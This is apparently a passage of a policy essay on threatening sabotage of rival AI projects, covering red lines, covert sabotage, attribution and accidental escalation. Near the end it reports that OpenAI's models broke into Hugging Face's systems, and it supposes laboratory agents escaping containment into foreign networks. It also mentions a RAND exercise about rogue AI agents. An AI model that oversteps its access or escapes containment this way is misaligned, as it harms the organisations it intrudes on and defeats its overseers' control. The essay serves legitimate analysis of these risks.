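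A threat that creates a shared risk works only if the risk ends when the target complies. An article in Military Strategy Magazine lists Schelling's conditions for coercion, which include a believable promise of relief and enough time to comply, and criticizes them for assuming a good deal of control over events. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a threat that works because nobody has full control. The two are compatible only if the threatening state gives up control over how the process might end but keeps the ability to stop it.

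An attacker would not fully control the effects of cyber sabotage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations. Code meant to spoil a training run might also disable a hospital that rents computers in the same data center. The attacker would then have started a much larger dispute than it intended, and might not be able to stop the code.

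### Whether compliance ends the danger

Suppose a state wants people to direct the research at a rival's AI project. The project could face any of three kinds of danger:

- **A stated response.** The state announces that it will disable the project if AI systems start designing their successors without people in charge.
- **A rising risk.** The state starts interfering with the unsupervised research. The risk of serious damage rises every month and ends when people take charge again.
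- **A general danger.** Relations are so bad that an attack could come in any month, however the project conducts its research.

The table uses invented numbers for each danger. As in the earlier example, careless development takes 12 months and careful development takes 24. The stated response stops 80 percent of careless projects. The rising risk is 2 percent in the first month, 4 percent in the second and so on, and the careful project is one that began carelessly but complied after three months. The general danger is 4 percent a month.

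| Kind of danger | Chance that the careful project finishes | Chance that the careless project finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated response | 100% | 20% |
| Rising risk | 88% | 18% |
| General danger | 38% | 61% |

The stated response and the rising risk both give a project reason to be careful. The general danger gives it reason to hurry, because the careless project is exposed to that danger for half as long. The general danger therefore has the same effect as a progress-based threat, even if nobody has made one.

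A risk that rises over time has little effect on a project that is nearly finished. A careless project with three months left would have an 88 percent chance of finishing, so the state would have to start early or begin with a higher risk.

A project might face more than one of these dangers. If the general danger continued alongside the rising risk, the careful project would have a 33 percent chance of finishing and the careless one 11 percent. A project would still do better by being careful, but two out of three careful projects would fail anyway, and their owners might reasonably doubt that being careful had helped.

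RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some reason to expect a general danger. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain by cooperating. In the one-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Repeated rounds help players cooperate in many other games, but they made the competition less stable in this one. However, the model is about national policy and doesn't cover a threat that spares careful laboratories.

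People playing governments have also attacked for reasons unrelated to safety. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in a game called Intelligence Rising, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Companies in the game often emphasized safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes in MIRI's critique, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but neither stopped, an outcome close to a general danger that everyone has learned to live with.

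RAND has studied which beliefs would make a preventive attack more likely, and the ones in its conclusion, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, don't concern how carefully anyone is working. RAND concludes that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

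### How vague a red line can be

Abecassis wants red lines that a state can communicate clearly and monitor, because a project can't comply with a demand it doesn't understand. Hendrycks and Khoja think vagueness can be useful. They point out that much of the law uses deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrains people, whereas tax law, which is written to be precise, is unusually fragile. They would start with ambiguous red lines and clarify them through continuing talks. If talks failed, early, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

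Suppose a cautious laboratory plans a training run three times larger than its last. Its staff direct the research, and its tests are thorough. A rival has said it will disable "destabilizing" projects, and nobody at the laboratory knows whether that includes the new run.

The managers might cancel it. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly call this a success for ambiguity, since the laboratory would stay further back than a precise limit required. But a bolder laboratory could interpret the same warning in its own favor and go ahead. The vague threat would then have given the bolder laboratory the lead by holding back the more cautious one.

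A vague threat might instead lead the managers to hurry, because they have to guess what would provoke the rival. Suppose the run would take two months without thorough testing and five months with it. If they think the rival would become more alarmed the longer the run went on, but would accept a system once it was finished, the extra three months look like the most dangerous part of the plan. If they think the rival cares only about the size of the run, cutting the tests gains them nothing and they would do better to make the run smaller.

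The best-known examples of useful ambiguity differ from the AI case. Abecassis mentions American policy on Taiwan, which is deliberately unclear about whether the United States would fight, but the act it is meant to deter, a large-scale attack on the island, is fairly clear. Hendrycks and Khoja give the similar example of American threats against destructive cyberattacks, where a country can stay far from the limit without giving up anything it does every day. An AI laboratory approaches the limit through its ordinary work. It can comply without knowing exactly how a rival would respond to a violation, but it needs to know which acts would count as violations.

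The comparison with law is also imperfect because saboteurs don't publish explanations of their decisions. Courts do, so the meaning of "reasonable" becomes clearer over time, and a company can ask a lawyer what earlier judgments mean. Talks could partly make up for this if a laboratory's government could ask about a planned run and get an answer within a week or two, though asking would reveal the laboratory's plans.

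A project can learn where the limit is from a rival's early responses, but only if they are mild. Suppose the rival would object at one of ten possible sizes of training run, and the project doesn't know which. If the project increases its runs one size at a time and the rival spoils the first run that goes too far, the project loses one run and learns the limit. If the rival instead responds by destroying the data center, the project learns the limit too late to use the information. And if every run risks that response, the managers may prefer to go straight to the largest size rather than increase gradually.

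Clear limits also have a drawback, since a reckless project can work right up to them. A state could reduce this problem with the pledge discussed earlier, which spares projects that meet agreed standards and leaves its response to all others uncertain. A cautious laboratory that believed the pledge would then know how to avoid being targeted, while a reckless one still wouldn't know how much it could do without provoking a response.

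### What a target learns from covert sabotage

Covert sabotage is a poor way to show a project where the limit is, because AI training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. A saboteur could hide among such faults. The Stuxnet worm went further and sent normal readings to operators while it damaged Iran's centrifuges. That made the sabotage harder to find, but an engineer who blames a faulty part will replace it and carry on with the program.

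A project might take years to recognize covert sabotage from its failures alone. Suppose a project normally suffers a serious failure in 20 percent of months, sabotage raises this to 30 percent, and the managers initially think sabotage as likely as not. After one bad month they should think it 60 percent likely, and a good month should then lower that estimate slightly. With no other evidence, they would need about nine years on average to become 95 percent sure. If sabotage raised the failure rate to 60 percent, they would need only eight or nine months, but the project's investigators would probably have found the cause by then.

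Ordinary failures can be just as misleading after the project complies. Suppose the managers correctly guess that a rival is responsible and put people back in charge. The rival immediately stops, but the project still has a 49 percent chance of at least one serious failure in the next three months. If one happens, the managers may conclude that the rival broke its promise and that they gave up their faster methods for nothing.

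Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, or knowing who attacked. They are right if the purpose is to stop the project. Investors who expect the most ambitious training runs to fail have less reason to pay for them, whoever causes the failures. A spoiled run also delays a project even if its managers don't suspect sabotage.

Sabotage can change how a project works only if the managers connect the damage with their own conduct. Usually they also have to know who caused it, because different rivals may want different things. For example, China might want people to stay in charge of the research, while Russia might want the research to end. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that early acts of sabotage can carry a message therefore applies only when the target recognizes the sabotage, but their claim about attribution applies either way.

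A project could in principle learn from covert sabotage without identifying the saboteur. If its unsupervised research kept failing while its supervised research went well, the managers might give up unsupervised research because it didn't work. They would need many attempts to notice the pattern, or sabotage severe enough to make it obvious.

A saboteur could also identify itself privately, for example by telling the rival government when the next failure will occur and what would prevent it. That would prove responsibility without a public accusation that the rival might feel obliged to answer. But Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, explain that cyber weapons often lose their value once a state reveals them, because the target repairs the weakness. With each clear message, the saboteur could lose one of its ways into the rival's computers. Booth and Reddie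 also note that a state often can't tell whether an intruder it finds is there to spy, to prepare an attack or to send a warning.

Officials would have to work this out under pressure. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players, who included former federal officials, struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time for the decision to be useful. The campaign blurred the boundaries between protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack. A project hit only by covert sabotage would have even less evidence to work from.

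### A hair-trigger balance

The threatening state also has trouble interpreting events. Rehman and colleagues warned in 2025 that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical moment of danger. They expected each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and thought it could easily misjudge what it saw. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay.

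Attacking on a hair trigger would undermine the incentive to be careful because complying takes time. A laboratory might need weeks to put people back in charge of its research and longer to prove it. If the rival believes it has only days to act, it can't wait for the proof. It may attack a laboratory that was about to comply, and other laboratories would learn that complying late doesn't protect them.

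Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make the situation calmer. They may be right if those measures are already in place, but states that adopted the threats first and left the inspections for later would face a higher risk of sudden escalation without the measures meant to reduce it.

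In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their strategy, Frelinger and Mueller compare the problem to the early Cold War. In the 1950s both superpowers worried that a surprise attack might disarm them. By the late 1960s their nuclear forces could survive one, so leaders no longer had to respond immediately and had some room for error. Frelinger calls time "an asset." A state that could survive a rival's AI breakthrough could likewise give a careless project a few months to change its methods before attacking it.

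How much time officials think they have seems to matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants recommended different American responses to the development of an AGI depending on how long they thought they had to act. Those who believed that AGI gave a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them might also have removed a chance for somebody to point out that the project was being careful.

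RAND has built a game, Breakwater, to explore when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or force against the other's AI industry, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game doesn't yet settle whether such a rivalry would escalate easily into attacks. It would be useful to run it with some players' projects visibly more careful than others, to see whether rivals refrained from attacking the careful ones.

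### When an accident looks like an attack

In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as described earlier. OpenAI eventually explained what had happened. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from machines belonging to a leading American company. To them, it could have been an accident or American intelligence using the company as cover.

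Sabotage threats would make the hostile explanation more plausible. If Washington had announced that it was ready to disable dangerous Chinese AI projects, and the agents had entered a Chinese laboratory, the intrusion would look like the attack Washington had threatened. China might retaliate against an American project that had done nothing to provoke it.

Governments can start to act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes an analysis in *The National Interest* of an incident on 26 September 2026. According to this account, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the error.

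Automatic defenses could leave governments even less time to work out what had happened. Experts in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University warned that one country's AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own, and the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. If the activity involved nuclear command systems, the two governments might have only minutes. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline on which each side could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Neither government has formally adopted the experts' proposals.

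A government that called a hotline to say an attack was an accident might not be believed, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The caller would be more convincing if it shut down the agents at once, handed over their records and helped to repair the damage. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and officials would have required such evidence to do it.

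A threat against unsafe conduct discourages that call, even though the call could prevent a war. If an American laboratory's agents escape and enter a foreign ministry's network, the laboratory has failed to contain its systems, which is one of the things the threat is meant to prevent. Admitting the accident would mean confessing to the violation and inviting sabotage, but if the United States said nothing, the other government might suspect a deliberate attack.

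States could exempt accidents that a government reports quickly and helps to investigate. American aviation has a similar rule, under which pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations can avoid a penalty. The exemption would have to exclude repeated accidents of the same kind, or a careless laboratory could keep reporting them without improving its containment. It would also require the laboratory to hand over records, which could alarm the rival by showing how advanced the agents were.
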